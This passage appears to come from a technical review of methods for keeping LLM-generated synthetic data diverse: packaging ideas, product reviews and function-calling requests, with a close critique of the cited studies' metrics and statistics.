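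Typicality bias in preference data also can't be the whole cause of the loss of diversity. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from Tulu-3, a 70-billion-parameter model with published versions from each stage of training. On their scale, the base model scored 45.4%, the version after supervised fine-tuning 20.8%, and the version after preference training 10.8%. So about 70% of the loss came before the model was trained on any preference judgements. Jang and colleagues also found a strong collapse in Mistral-7B, whose public description mentions supervised fine-tuning but no preference training from human feedback.

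The examples used in fine-tuning may affect diversity as much as the method does. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared versions of the open model Olmo 3. One version, trained on reasoning written by only two other models, lost 62% of the base model's diversity in supervised fine-tuning. Another, trained on a broader mix of examples, lost 38% in that stage and a further 23 points in preference training. Researchers can sometimes find the texts responsible for repetition. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's recurring stories about lighthouses and characters named Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

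Karouzos and colleagues also found that the loss of diversity is mainly in meaning. In story writing, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the reasoning version, while the score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A check that counts shared words would score the reasoning version's stories as more varied, so a memory of accepted items has to compare meanings.

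### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling, a method that Zhang and colleagues propose, changes only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of one joke. They reason that a request for one joke draws the most typical joke, while the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a varied set. When they asked models to list US states with probabilities, the probabilities came close to how often each state's name appears in a large collection of web pages.

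That comparison works because the possible answers are known and countable. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) notes that Zhang and colleagues checked the stated probabilities only on closed sets of this kind, such as states, countries and programming languages. For packaging ideas there is no such list, and it isn't clear when two ideas are the same.

The prompt can also set a limit, for example by asking for answers that each have a probability below 0.10. The limit is only an instruction, and no program discards answers above it. Even so, lower limits generally produced more diverse poems, stories and jokes with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

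Asking for probabilities seems to help less than asking for several answers. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 competition mathematics questions, which they used to train three small models. The models' average accuracy on three tests was 30.6% when the questions came from single requests, 34.3% when they came in lists of five, and 36.1% when the lists included probabilities. Without this training, the models scored 32.8%, so training on questions from single requests lowered their accuracy. About two thirds of the improvement over single requests came from the list alone. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports no consistent benefit from the probabilities. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, adding probabilities raised coverage of the valid answers from 92% to 94% for Llama 8B but lowered it from 93% to 87% for GPT-4o.

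A list of five also can't prevent repetition between calls. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* notes that methods for diversifying a small set of answers start to produce repeats in longer searches. In the exam-question test, each call already returned five questions, and a third of the late ones were still near-copies.

### The three parts of Dynamic Context Evolution

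Lingo and Chhajer turned the stated probability into a check. For every idea, the generator writes a name, a description, a category and an estimate of how likely the idea is. The program discards any idea with an estimate of 0.10 or more. In their example, the program rejects a smart water bottle rated 0.45 and keeps a shipping container, rated 0.03, whose walls of compressed farm waste later turn into fertiliser.

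It isn't clear what the estimate is supposed to measure. Lingo and Chhajer define it as the chance that another language model, given the same request, would produce the same idea. The prompt in their appendix instead asks for the probability that the idea would appear among all possible responses. This probability could be tiny for any specific idea, even an obvious one.

The second part is the memory, a database that holds the embedding of every accepted idea. The program rejects a new idea if its similarity to any accepted idea exceeds 0.85. Like the index in *CuratorKIT*, the database stays on disk between sessions.

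The third part is a prompt that changes with every batch. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) describes a simpler version for GPT-4, whose context had room for only about 80 product ideas. To generate more, the researchers had the model summarise its earlier ideas and put the summaries before the next request. Lingo and Chhajer's prompt contains a smaller but more carefully chosen part of the collection. It lists the ten most recent ideas, five from the most crowded regions of the embedding space, and the number of ideas in each category. By the end of a run, the prompt includes only 15 of about 950 accepted ideas, so the memory check is still needed to catch copies of the others.

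The prompt also includes one of four instructions, which take turns:

- write ideas for the rarest categories;
- reverse an assumption that recent ideas have in common;
- approach the problem as someone from another industry would, such as aerospace;
- obey an extreme constraint.

One such constraint was that the packaging must cost nothing to produce, and the model generated the idea of containers made of compressed coffee grounds. The first 40% of the batches are for broad exploration, and the rest are mainly for filling gaps.

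This system gives the generator feedback on the state of the collection and moves on to the next batch. Unlike the systems for tweets and clinical records, it doesn't retry rejected items or report why they failed.

The instruction about rare categories worked least well. Each instruction covered 250 packaging ideas, and this one led to 23 of the 50 rejections in the run, compared with five for the instruction about extreme constraints. Lingo and Chhajer suggest that new ideas are harder to find in sparse categories. The generator also produced 707 different category labels for 950 ideas, so almost every category was rare and the instruction gave little guidance.

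### What each part adds

Lingo and Chhajer ran the packaging task with different combinations of the three parts to separate their effects. Each run used GPT-5-mini, 200 batches and a different random seed (the number that sets the starting point for random choices). Where the table gives one cluster count for several runs, that count comes from a single run.

| Version | Runs | Late ideas that repeat early ones | Clusters at the end | Diversity score of last batch as share of first |
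|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 3 | 5.6% | 2, 14, 17 | 20.4% |
| Self-rating | 2 | 3.2% | 14 | 22.4% |
| Self-rating and memory | 3 | 0% | 2 | 22.1% |
| Memory | 1 | 0% | 9 | 26.1% |
| Changing prompt | 1 | 2.8% | 17 | 24.7% |
| Changing prompt and memory | 1 | 0% | 19 | 25.8% |
| All three parts | 3 | 0% | 18, 18, 17 | 23.6% |

Every version with a memory has 0% repetition by definition, because the memory rejects exactly the ideas that count as repeats, which are those with a similarity above 0.85 to an early idea. This result confirms that the program works, but it is not evidence that the collection is diverse.

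Lingo and Chhajer therefore repeated the measurement with a different embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The versions they retested, with self-rating and memory or with all three parts, stayed at 0%. But the run without any checks fell to 0.8%, about two of the 250 late ideas. So whether packaging ideas have a repetition problem depends on the embedding model.

The number of clusters is meant to show how broad the ideas are. HDBSCAN groups ideas that lie close together in the embedding space, with at least five ideas in each cluster. The full system ended with 18 clusters and the memory alone with 9. This fits the idea that a memory can only reject what the generator writes, while a changing prompt can lead the generator to other subjects. The self-rating doesn't seem necessary for breadth, since the changing prompt and memory reached 19 clusters without it.

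The evidence is limited, however. The memory-only version was run only once, and its count of 9 clusters could easily be chance, since the three runs without checks ranged from 2 to 17. The result also depends on the minimum cluster size. With a minimum of three ideas, the runs without checks averaged 33 clusters and the full system averaged 20. The most reliable finding is that the full system gave nearly the same count in all three runs.

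The diversity score in the last column is Lingo and Chhajer's own measure:

score of a batch = average of (1 − self-rating) × (1 − similarity to the nearest stored idea)

An idea rated 0.03 whose nearest neighbour has a similarity of 0.70 scores 0.97 × 0.30, or about 0.29. Scores fall during a run because new ideas have more and more neighbours. The full system kept 23.6% of its initial score and the version without checks kept 20.4%, but the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.50). It couldn't have been, because the Wilcoxon signed-rank test can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.25 with only three pairs of runs. The score is also noisy, since each batch contains at most five ideas. With the other embedding model, the version without checks kept more than the full system in the run that was checked (32.7% against 28.7%).

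The changing prompt had a clearer effect on the number of rejections. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, the self-rating and memory rejected 30.1% of the packaging ideas. Adding the changing prompt reduced this to 11.0%, so collecting 1,000 ideas would take about 1,120 candidates instead of 1,430, although each prompt is longer. With GPT-5-mini, rejections fell from 15.5% to 8.1% for exam questions, but only from 5.7% to 5.0% for packaging ideas. These comparisons rest on one run per setting, but they suggest that the changing prompt helps most when the generator often repeats itself.

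### Dataset size and the exam-question classifier

Loosening the similarity limit from 0.80 to 0.95 raised the number of packaging ideas kept from 869 to 999 out of 1,000. Repetition, still measured at a similarity of 0.85, was 0% at limits up to 0.90 and 2.5% at 0.95. The zero at 0.90 is more informative than those at lower limits, because the memory would have accepted ideas with similarities between 0.85 and 0.90. In this domain, raising the limit from 0.85 to 0.90 kept 44 more ideas, and no late ideas repeated early ones.

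To test whether the data were useful for training, Lingo and Chhajer also trained DeBERTa-base, a small language model, to predict the category of an exam question from its text. They grouped the generator's own labels into broader categories and dropped any category with fewer than ten questions. They trained each classifier on 80% of its data and tested it on the remaining 20%. The F1 score combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels that the classifier finds.

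| Source of exam questions | Categories | Training questions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | Five largest | 355 | 83.8% |
| Self-rating and memory, limit 0.85 | Five largest | 147 | 43.5% |
| All three parts, limit 0.85 | Five largest | 54 | 12.7% |
| No checks | All with ten or more questions | 688 | 33.2% |
| All three parts, limit 0.85 | All with ten or more questions | 197 | 1.2% |
| All three parts, limit 0.90 | Five | 164 | 44.9% |

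Lingo and Chhajer conclude that the filtered data did badly because it had too few examples, and that the looser limit fixed this. But the classifier scored 1.2% with the 197 filtered questions and 44.9% with only 164 questions under the looser limit, so the number of examples can't be the only reason. The number of categories also differed. In the filtered data, the five largest categories averaged fewer than 14 questions each and no category had fewer than ten, so the 197 questions must have covered about twenty categories. That gave the classifier around ten training questions per category, compared with 33 in the set of 164.

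The similarity check wasn't the main reason for the shortage either, since it rejected only 81 of the 1,000 questions. Most of the remaining 919 were dropped later because their labels were spread over many small categories, as one would expect from a prompt that asks for rare categories. The five largest categories contained 68 questions, 54 for training and 14 for testing.

For the same reason, the looser limit can't explain the recovery by itself. Even if it had admitted all 81 rejected questions, and all of them had belonged to the five largest categories, the total would have risen from 68 to only 149, while the new run had 205. The new run's labels must have been distributed differently, perhaps only because it was a separate run.

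The lowest scores come from a classifier that had learned almost nothing. With 54 examples in groups of 16 and three passes through the data, it was updated only 12 times, compared with 69 times for the 355 unfiltered examples. A classifier that gave every question the same label would score 12.7% if four of the 14 test questions had that label, and 1.2% if four of 50 did. These match the two reported scores, which therefore probably contain no information about the quality of the questions.

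The 83.8% for unfiltered data may be too high, because a random split can put a question in the training set and its near-copy in the test set, where the classifier can label it correctly from memorisation. The risk is serious here because a third of the late questions nearly repeat early ones.

In packaging, the filtered data scored 30.5% and the unfiltered data 15.2%, with all categories included. The class structure is unclear here too. Lingo and Chhajer report nine categories for the 950 filtered ideas, so the five largest should contain at least 528 ideas, but their comparison of the largest categories uses only 190. The two comparisons must have grouped the labels differently, and the higher score may reflect an easier set of categories.

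A fair comparison would use the same categories and the same number of questions per category for each method, and test every classifier on one shared set of questions written by people. The closest match in the table is between the 147 questions from self-rating and memory and the 164 from the full system with the looser limit. Their scores are almost the same, at 43.5% and 44.9%.

### Ratings that follow the request

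The self-rating is the weakest of the three parts. In the packaging run without checks, the generator rated its ideas but had no instruction to aim for low ratings. It rated 852 of 1,000 ideas at 0.10 or higher, and the filter would have rejected all 852.

When the self-rating filter was in use, the prompt also asked for surprising ideas with a probability below 0.10. Of 1,000 ideas, 943 passed both the self-rating filter and the memory check. The memory check rejected the other 57, so the self-rating filter rejected none. The full system shows the same pattern, with 950 accepted ideas and 5.0% rejected as near-copies. The exam questions and the runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 do too, since the accepted items and near-copies in each add up to 1,000, within rounding.

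Either the instruction made nearly all the ideas unusual, or the generator wrote similar ideas and gave them lower numbers. The rejections favour the second explanation. The run without checks produced 30 near-copies of earlier ideas, while the run with the instruction and the memory produced 57. If the generator had moved to rarer ideas, near-copies should have become less common, unless it also repeats certain favourites when asked for unusual ideas, as happened when 37 took over from 42. However, late ideas repeated early ones somewhat less often with the self-rating alone, at 3.2% compared with 5.6%. This compares only two runs with three, but the ideas may have changed to some extent.

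The results with other limits also suggest that the ratings depend on the number requested in the prompt. With a rating limit of 0.05, only 564 ideas passed. If the prompt still asked for ratings below 0.10, as the published template does, several hundred ideas had ratings between 0.05 and 0.10, just under the requested number. The stricter limit gave the best diversity score, 31.4%, which Lingo and Chhajer take as evidence that removing obvious ideas improves the collection. But a collection of 564 ideas is also sparser than one of 950, so new ideas are further from their nearest neighbours, which raises the score even if the ratings are meaningless.

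Lingo and Chhajer accept that the ratings aren't accurate probabilities but argue that they still separate obvious ideas from unusual ones. They tested this by comparing the ratings from the run without checks with each idea's distance from the centre of the data in the embedding space. Obvious ideas should lie closer to the centre. The correlation was −0.065, which has the right sign but explains less than half a percent of the variation, so there is little evidence that the ratings make this distinction. The result doesn't prove that the ratings are useless, because distance from the centre is a crude measure and a very common idea can belong to a popular group far from the middle.

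The paper mainly argues that the two filters reject different ideas. Of the 852 ideas with high ratings, 96.9% were not near-copies and would have passed the memory check. But 97.0% of all 1,000 ideas would have passed it, so a filter that rejected 852 ideas at random would be expected to give about the same result.

Self-scoring had the same weakness in *NaiAD*, but here the prompt even states the number an idea needs to pass. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by treating the limit as an instruction and measuring the diversity of the texts separately. They also found that larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity from their method as smaller ones, so their results may not carry over to GPT-5-mini. That model's API offered no temperature setting, which ruled out a comparison with changing the temperature, a simpler way to vary the output.

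A blind rating could settle the question with little effort. A separate call, with no mention of a limit, would rate ideas from both kinds of run in random order. If the instruction really produced less obvious ideas, their ratings should stay lower. A more direct test, based on Lingo and Chhajer's own definition, would be to give the same request to other language models several hundred times and count how often each idea comes up.

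## Product reviews with instructions added after failed measurements

Lingo and Chhajer's program rewrites its prompt before every batch. In *Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Review Generation with Diverse Writing Styles Using LLMs* (2025), Atwal, Tieu and colleagues instead add an instruction only after a measurement fails. They generated product reviews that a company such as eBay, where one of them works, could use to train models without exposing its customers. The reviews had to be varied and free of details that might identify a real reviewer.

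### From a failed measure to an instruction

The loop starts with a base prompt that asks for realistic and varied reviews. The generator writes a whole batch, and the program then measures six things:

- the variety of words;
- the variety of meaning;
- how well the sentiment fits the star ratings;
- outliers, which are reviews unlike the others in content or style;
- duplicates of earlier reviews;
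- the mix of lengths, with a target such as 25% of reviews at ten words or fewer and 10% above 80.

Each measure has its own pool of prewritten instructions. When a batch fails a measure, the program adds an instruction from that pool to the matching section of the next prompt. The instruction doesn't identify the reviews that caused the failure. For some measures, such as the mix of review lengths, it couldn't, because they describe the whole batch rather than any single review.

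The program keeps every batch, including those that failed. This avoids selection bias, but the faulty early batches stay in the data.

An instruction for a batch can also overcorrect, which means that it fixes one fault but goes too far or causes another. It affects every review that follows, whereas the feedback on a rejected earthquake tweet affects only the next tries at that tweet. Atwal and colleagues do not describe a step for removing an instruction once the reviews pass the measurement that prompted it. A request for shorter reviews could therefore stay in the prompt after the mix of lengths is right and make later batches too short.

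### The limit of three instructions

Each measure can have at most three active instructions. If word variety fails five times in a row, the first three failures each add an instruction to the prompt, the fourth replaces the oldest instruction, and the fifth replaces the next oldest. Without a limit, the prompt would grow with every failure, and Atwal and colleagues expect that the generator would start to ignore important instructions.

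Later experiments support this concern. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) gave models up to 20 instructions at once, such as a word limit or a required heading, and checked each one with a program. The models followed about 96% of instructions given singly. With 16 at once, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 62%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 54% and GPT-5-mini 26%. However, some of these instructions contradicted each other, and simple ones are easier to combine. In *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026), all 24 model configurations followed at least 92% of the instructions when given ten, each requiring a particular keyword.

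The limit of three instructions applies to each measure separately, so the prompt can still contain 18 instructions if six measures fail. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports that compliance drops distinctly for nearly all models when a prompt has more than 15 instructions. Atwal and colleagues didn't test other limits, so there is no evidence that three is the best choice.

### Two measures of variety

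The measure for words is the share of unique word sequences:

share = different sequences of n words ÷ all sequences of n words

In "great fit great price", three of the four words are different, which gives 75%. All three two-word sequences are different, which gives 100%.

The share also depends on the amount of text. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022) showed in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* that it falls as texts get longer, even if the words come from the same distribution, because fewer of the added words are new. For single words, it is 0.4% in the 2.5 million real Amazon reviews that Atwal and colleagues measured, compared with 14% to 24% in their synthetic sets. This difference comes largely from the size of the real collection and doesn't mean that people write more repetitively.

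To measure meaning, Atwal and colleagues use Word2Vec, a small neural network that learns a vector for each word from the words around it. They remove common words such as "the" and average the vectors of the rest to get one vector per review. The distance between two reviews is 1 minus their embedding similarity.

A minimum spanning tree then connects all the reviews with the smallest possible total distance. One way to build it is to take the pairs from closest to furthest apart and link each pair unless a chain of links already connects them. A set of n reviews needs n − 1 links, called edges, and the score is the average length of these edges.

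Suppose reviews A and B complain about a broken zip, while C and D praise a warm coat. The distances are 0.1 for A–B and C–D, 0.5 for B–C, 0.6 for A–C and B–D, and 0.7 for A–D. The tree consists of A–B, C–D and B–C, so the average edge length is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.5) ÷ 3, or about 0.23. Four reviews that all lie 0.4 apart would score 0.40.

A plain average over all six pairs would reverse the ranking of the two sets, giving 0.43 and 0.40, because four of the pairs span the gap between the zips and the coats. *Directed Diversity* (Cox, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which Atwal and colleagues cite as their inspiration, uses the tree because it handles such clusters better. The paper applies it to selecting varied prompts for people writing messages to encourage exercise.

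Exact copies have a distance of zero, and Atwal and colleagues leave zero-length edges out of the average. A set full of copies could therefore still score well, so they also report the share of distinct reviews.

### Results for the three prompts

The Level 1 prompt contains example reviews and an instruction to write new ones in the same style. Level 2 is a longer fixed prompt that requires varied vocabulary, a unique experience in each review and realistic sentiment, and restricts the subject to fashion and clothing. Atwal and colleagues ran these two levels on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models. They ran Level 3, the adaptive prompt, only on GPT-4o.

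| Measure | Claude, Level 1 | Claude, Level 2 | GPT-4o, Level 1 | GPT-4o, Level 2 | GPT-4o, Level 3 | Real reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique single words | 16.7% | 14.8% | 14.2% | 14.2% | 23.9% | 0.4% |
| Unique two-word sequences | 51.8% | 66.6% | 67.7% | 70.3% | 79.4% | 17.0% |
| Unique three-word sequences | 71.1% | 87.4% | 93.4% | 92.7% | 95.9% | 65.9% |
| Average tree edge (millionths) | 43 | 18 | 78 | 26 | 914 | 64,200 |
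| Distinct reviews | 87.4% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 95.7% |
| Sentiment score | 0.900 | 0.894 | 0.921 | 0.923 | 0.906 | 0.904 |
| Named entities per review | 0.204 | 0.526 | 0.164 | 0.265 | 0.262 | 0.711 |
| Nominal mentions per review | 2.62 | 5.89 | 1.65 | 3.82 | 2.45 | 7.64 |
| Named entities as share of words | 1.8% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Nominal mentions as share of words | 21.5% | 23.0% | 18.5% | 22.9% | 20.6% | 25.7% |
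| Nearest-neighbour distance of isolated writers (millionths) | 149 | 35 | 289 | 65 | 6,400 | 184,700 |

Asking for variety at Level 2 eliminated repeated reviews from Claude's set, where they had made up about an eighth of the total. GPT-4o's set had almost no repeats before the change. With both models, however, the reviews became longer and the average edge fell by more than half, which means the reviews were closer in meaning even though the prompt had asked for distinct ones.

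At Level 3, the average edge rose to 0.000914, 35 times the Level 2 value and 12 times the Level 1 value. The share of unique sequences also rose at every length, and 99.8% of the reviews were distinct.

### Other explanations for the distances

The narrower subject could explain part of the fall at Level 2, since reviews of jeans and jackets are more alike than reviews of jeans and kettles.

Length could explain much of the rest. Dividing the nominal mentions per review by their share of the words gives a rough average length. By this estimate, Claude's reviews grew from 12 to 26 words, and GPT-4o's grew from 9 to 17, then fell to 12 at Level 3. Averaging over more words moves each review's vector closer to the average of the whole set. If the words were independent draws, doubling their number would roughly halve the distances. Length alone would then reduce Claude's average edge from 43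 to about 20 millionths, close to the observed 18. It would reduce GPT-4o's from 78 to about 42, but the observed value was 26.

Length has a similar effect on some newer embedding models. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths. With DeBERTa-v3, the average similarity rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150, while with all-mpnet-base-v2 length had almost no effect. Liu and Shu didn't test averaged Word2Vec vectors, which Atwal and colleagues used, but *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) attributes this kind of similarity to averaging over varied content.

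Average length can't explain the jump at Level 3, because shortening the average review from 17 words to 12 would raise the edge only from 26 to about 36 millionths. The mix of lengths may matter more. The vector of a one-word review is the vector of that word, which can lie far from everything else. A few such reviews could raise the average considerably.

Atwal and colleagues also trained Word2Vec separately on each set, so the distances in the table aren't on a common scale. Using one embedding model for every set would make them comparable. An edge of 26 millionths corresponds to a similarity of 0.99997, although the linked reviews describe different clothes. The network had probably learned too little to distinguish them, perhaps because it was trained on only about 1,000 short reviews. The paper doesn't state the sizes of the synthetic sets, but Claude's counts per review are all multiples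 of 0.001, which is consistent with 1,000 reviews.

The comparison also lacks a control without feedback. Atwal and colleagues could have run the base prompt for the same number of batches, or included the same instructions from the start. Without such runs, readers can't separate the effect of the measurements from that of the instructions. The paper also omits the final prompt, the number of rounds and the pass thresholds. *Privasis* (2026) includes a test of this kind for a system that repeatedly revises synthetic records. When the researchers removed the part that protects diversity but kept revising, the records became much less varied in meaning.

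### The conflict between diversity and privacy

Atwal and colleagues measure two privacy risks, personal details and recognisable writing styles. For personal details, they count named entities (such as people, places and dates) and nominal mentions (which include pronouns and phrases such as "my daughter"). Neither count is among the six measures in the loop, so a batch full of personal details wouldn't trigger an instruction to leave them out.

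Both counts rose at Level 2. In one case, a short real review of a bow tie for a daughter became a synthetic review of a beanie that the daughter had worn ever since. Atwal and colleagues report a further notable rise in family terms at Level 3, but their table doesn't confirm it. All four Level 3 figures for personal details are higher than at Level 1, but three are lower than at Level 2.

The exception is the share of named entities, which may reflect labelling errors. When Atwal and colleagues inspected 1,000 real reviews with a high share of named entities, only 10% to 20% contained anything sensitive. Most of the others were very short, and the software had mistaken capitalised words for names. For example, it labelled "Cheaply" in "Cheaply made" as an organisation. The adaptive prompt asks for many very short reviews, which may make such errors more common. The counts include much besides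 family terms, so the number of family terms may still have risen, but the paper gives no separate figure for them.

Personal details in a synthetic review, such as a mention of a daughter, could identify a real person if the generator copied them from its training data or from the example reviews in the prompt, but not if it invented them. Atwal and colleagues didn't test for copying.

For writing style, privacy risk and diversity conflict because of how they are measured. Atwal and colleagues average each writer's reviews into one vector and count the writer as an outlier if this vector is unusually far from the others on average and also far from its nearest neighbour. Apart from ties, the spanning tree used to measure diversity always includes the link between a point and its nearest neighbour, because replacing a longer link with it would shorten the tree. If each writer has one review,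 the distance between a review and its nearest neighbour therefore counts towards both diversity and privacy risk.

In the table, the nearest-neighbour distance, which appears to mark the most isolated 1% of the writers, ranks all six sets in the same order as the average edge. This distance rose about a hundredfold between Levels 2 and 3. The real reviews are the most diverse and the most exposed. The loop can put instructions to make reviews less alike and to remove outliers in the same prompt, even though they push these distances in opposite directions.

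Methods designed to protect privacy face the same conflict. Differential privacy is a training method that formally limits how much any one person's record can influence a model. In *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025), stronger limits made texts shorter and reduced the variety of their word pairs by at least 10%. Four of the researchers behind the review system also worked on *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Large Language Model Fine-Tuning for Privacy-Preserving Text Rewriting* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which deliberately reduced variety by training a model to rewrite texts in more similar styles, so that their authors are harder to identify.

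### Steering by a score

A loop can also make the data worse if its target is wrong. The sentiment score compares the share of positive reviews at each star rating with a straight line from 0% at one star to 100% at five. The line passes through 50% at three stars, but only 33% of real three-star reviews are positive. Real reviews therefore score 0.904, lower than GPT-4o's reviews at Levels 1 and 2, so pushing the score towards 1 would make the data less realistic.

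A measure can also improve without much change in what it is supposed to represent. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) asked models for varied mathematics problems and essay feedback. Asking for variety reduced Self-BLEU by 34% and embedding similarity by 28% with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In mathematics, between a quarter and half of the Self-BLEU reduction disappeared when they replaced names and numbers with placeholders. Across all the models, the share of problems that only required a calculation fell from 81% to 64%, compared with 49% in problems written by people. Problems about analysing someone's reasoning remained rare.

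In their survey of quality measures, Zhang and colleagues call for testing whether these measures are sensitive enough to control a feedback loop. For the review system, one test would be to add known numbers of paraphrases, short reviews and personal details to a batch and see which scores change.

Another option is to plan the variety before generation. In *Where You Inject Diversity Matters*, Zhang, Xin and Zhong (2026) had models write a short outline for each text, with its own tone, perspective and focus, and then write the text from that outline. Across five tasks and four models, this produced more varied texts than reusing one prompt, at similar quality. For product reviews, an outline could also specify whether a family member appears, while a general instruction to vary the reviews leaves that choice to the model.

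## Requests for software tools with feedback on validity and diversity

A request written to train a software assistant has to lead to one particular action, whereas an odd product review can still be usable. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that generates such requests. Its feedback focuses on correctness when many attempts fail and on variety when most succeed.

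In function calling, a language model responds to a user by choosing a software function and filling in its parameters. *APIGen* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks about the weather in Palo Alto. The model writes `get_weather("Palo Alto", "today")`, and a program runs the function and returns the forecast.

Greenstein and colleagues create the function call first and then the request, much as CausalSynth draws the facts of a case before writing the record. One call was to getSalaryBenchmark, with the job role "Software Engineer" and the location "Melbourne". The plainest request was "What's the average salary for a Software Engineer in Melbourne?" Others were written as if by a career advisor, a city planner and someone asking casually about tech salaries in "Melb".

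Variation like this can drop a required value. "What do people in tech earn in Melbourne?" sounds natural but no longer names the job. A model trained on that request paired with the original call would learn to invent the missing job.

### Varied values

The values also need variety, or the training data will mostly contain calls about New York and US dollars. For each value, a language model lists 25 possibilities. The program picks five at random as candidates and adds the other 20 to the values already in use. It then chooses the candidate that spreads this enlarged set most evenly over clusters of similar values. Because the 20 extra values add to the clusters of common answers from the start, the program can choose a less common city such as Nairobi before the data contain many cities.

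Greenstein and colleagues compared the results with *ToolACE*, a dataset from a pipeline in which several agents write the dialogues. Of 20 currency values sampled from ToolACE, half were US dollars. Simply prompting a model for 20 values produced US dollars 16 times, while the new method produced 20 different values. An even spread suits a model that has to handle whatever currency a user names, though it isn't realistic, since users ask about dollars far more often than about the Bulgarian lev.

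### Five rounds for one request

The generator then writes five candidate requests for the call in each of five rounds. Its prompt contains the call, up to ten requests from the existing data and, after the first round, the earlier attempts with feedback.

An LLM judge compares each candidate with the function's description and the required values, writes out its reasoning, and answers yes or no. If a request should trigger two functions at once, the judge also checks that both are necessary and that the request supplies all the values. In one example, it rejected a request for a route from Sydney to Melbourne because the call specified Auckland to Boston.

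Valid candidates from all rounds go into one pool, which the program ranks by diversity after each round. After the fifth round, it adds the top-ranked candidate to the data. If the pool is empty, the call produces nothing.

The clinical loop stops at the first record that passes, but this one always generates 25 candidates and keeps at most one, so no more than 4% of candidates can enter the data, however good the generator is. The benefit is that few calls produce no request. Even if each candidate had only a 5% chance of passing, independently of the others, 72% of calls would still produce a request.

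The feedback for the next round has three parts: the diversity ranking, the judge's reasons for its rejections, and new guidance that a language model writes from both. Validity takes priority when the failure rate is high enough, but the appendix doesn't state the threshold. The guidance can also draw on an analysis of the existing data. In one sample, the analysis found mostly formal requests for information, many about TikTok videos or climate change, and the guidance was to include commands, opinions, hypothetical questions and different tones.

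Rewriting a request can't fix a fault in the function call it describes. One call chained two functions, the first to remove the watermark from a TikTok video and the second to fetch the video's details. The judge rejected the request because the second function could use the original link, which made the first unnecessary. The system checks for faulty chains earlier, but any chain it misses can use up all five rounds.

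### Eight measures, one ranking

To rank the valid candidates, the program adds each one to the dataset temporarily and calculates eight measures.

| Measure | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | More different words as a share of all words |
| Compression ratio | Less repetition, which makes the text harder to compress |
| Parse-tree entropy | Requests spread over more sentence structures |
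| Variance of length | A wider mix of short and long requests |
| Variance of reading level | A wider mix of simple and difficult requests |
| Paraphrase variety | Lower average embedding similarity between requests |
| Chamfer distance | A larger average distance from each request to its nearest neighbour |
| Vendi score | A larger effective number of distinct meanings |

These measures have different scales, so the program ranks the candidates on each one separately and combines the ranks by a formula called reciprocal rank fusion:

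score = sum over the eight measures of 1 ÷ (60 + rank)

With at most 25 candidates, the formula behaves much like an average of the ranks. A candidate that comes fifth on all eight measures scores 0.1231, slightly more than the 0.1227 for one that comes first on four and tenth on the other four. The formula uses only the ranks, not the size of the differences, so a request far more original than the next one gains only one place on that measure.

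The requests for software tools have no similarity threshold like the one for packaging ideas, so if all the valid candidates are dull, the least dull one still enters the data.

### What the extra rounds add

Greenstein and colleagues tested the value of repeated rounds by comparing 90 requests from their five-round dataset with 90 that they generated in a single round. The five-round requests scored higher on the eight measures used in the ranking and on four others. Nine of the twelve differences were statistically significant, including two on measures that the ranking didn't use, both of which concern meaning. The variance of length rose most, by 81%, and the variance of reading level rose by 33%.

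Two entropy scores show how much repetition the extra rounds removed. Entropy measures how evenly the requests spread over groups, and for 90 requests it peaks at log₂ 90, or 6.4919, when each is in its own group. The five-round set reached this maximum for both sentence structure and meaning. The one-round set scored 6.3640 on both, the value for two groups of three, one pair and 82 requests on their own. So eight requests shared a group with another, probably the same eight on both measures.

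This may not be due to the feedback. Five rounds produce 25 candidates and one round produces five, so the ranking also drew on a larger pool. Greenstein and colleagues also don't say whether the two sets used the same calls, and part of the difference could come from the subjects of the requests.

A simpler method achieved much of the same variety. Greenstein and colleagues had a language model write four paraphrases of each ToolACE request and picked one at random. This closed 97% of the gap between the original ToolACE requests and their own data in type-token ratio, 65% in Chamfer distance and 51% in Vendi score. The remaining gap in meaning may exist because the two datasets use different functions, since a paraphrase keeps the subject of the original request. The judge did not check the paraphrases, so some may have lost a required value.

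### An LLM judge or a fixed rule

During development, roughly 20% to 50% of items failed at a given stage, in automatic checks or informal reviews, before Greenstein and colleagues tightened the prompts and thresholds. This estimate does not apply to the finished system. The researchers didn't generate an unfiltered dataset for comparison because most of the pairs would have been invalid or misleading.

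A fixed rule for the salary request might require the words "Software Engineer" and "Melbourne". It would reject the request about "Melb", just as the location rule rejected #SanFrancisco. It would also accept "I'm a Software Engineer in Melbourne, so what do sales managers earn in Sydney?", which needs a different call. An LLM judge can get both cases right because it can consider what the user wants to know.

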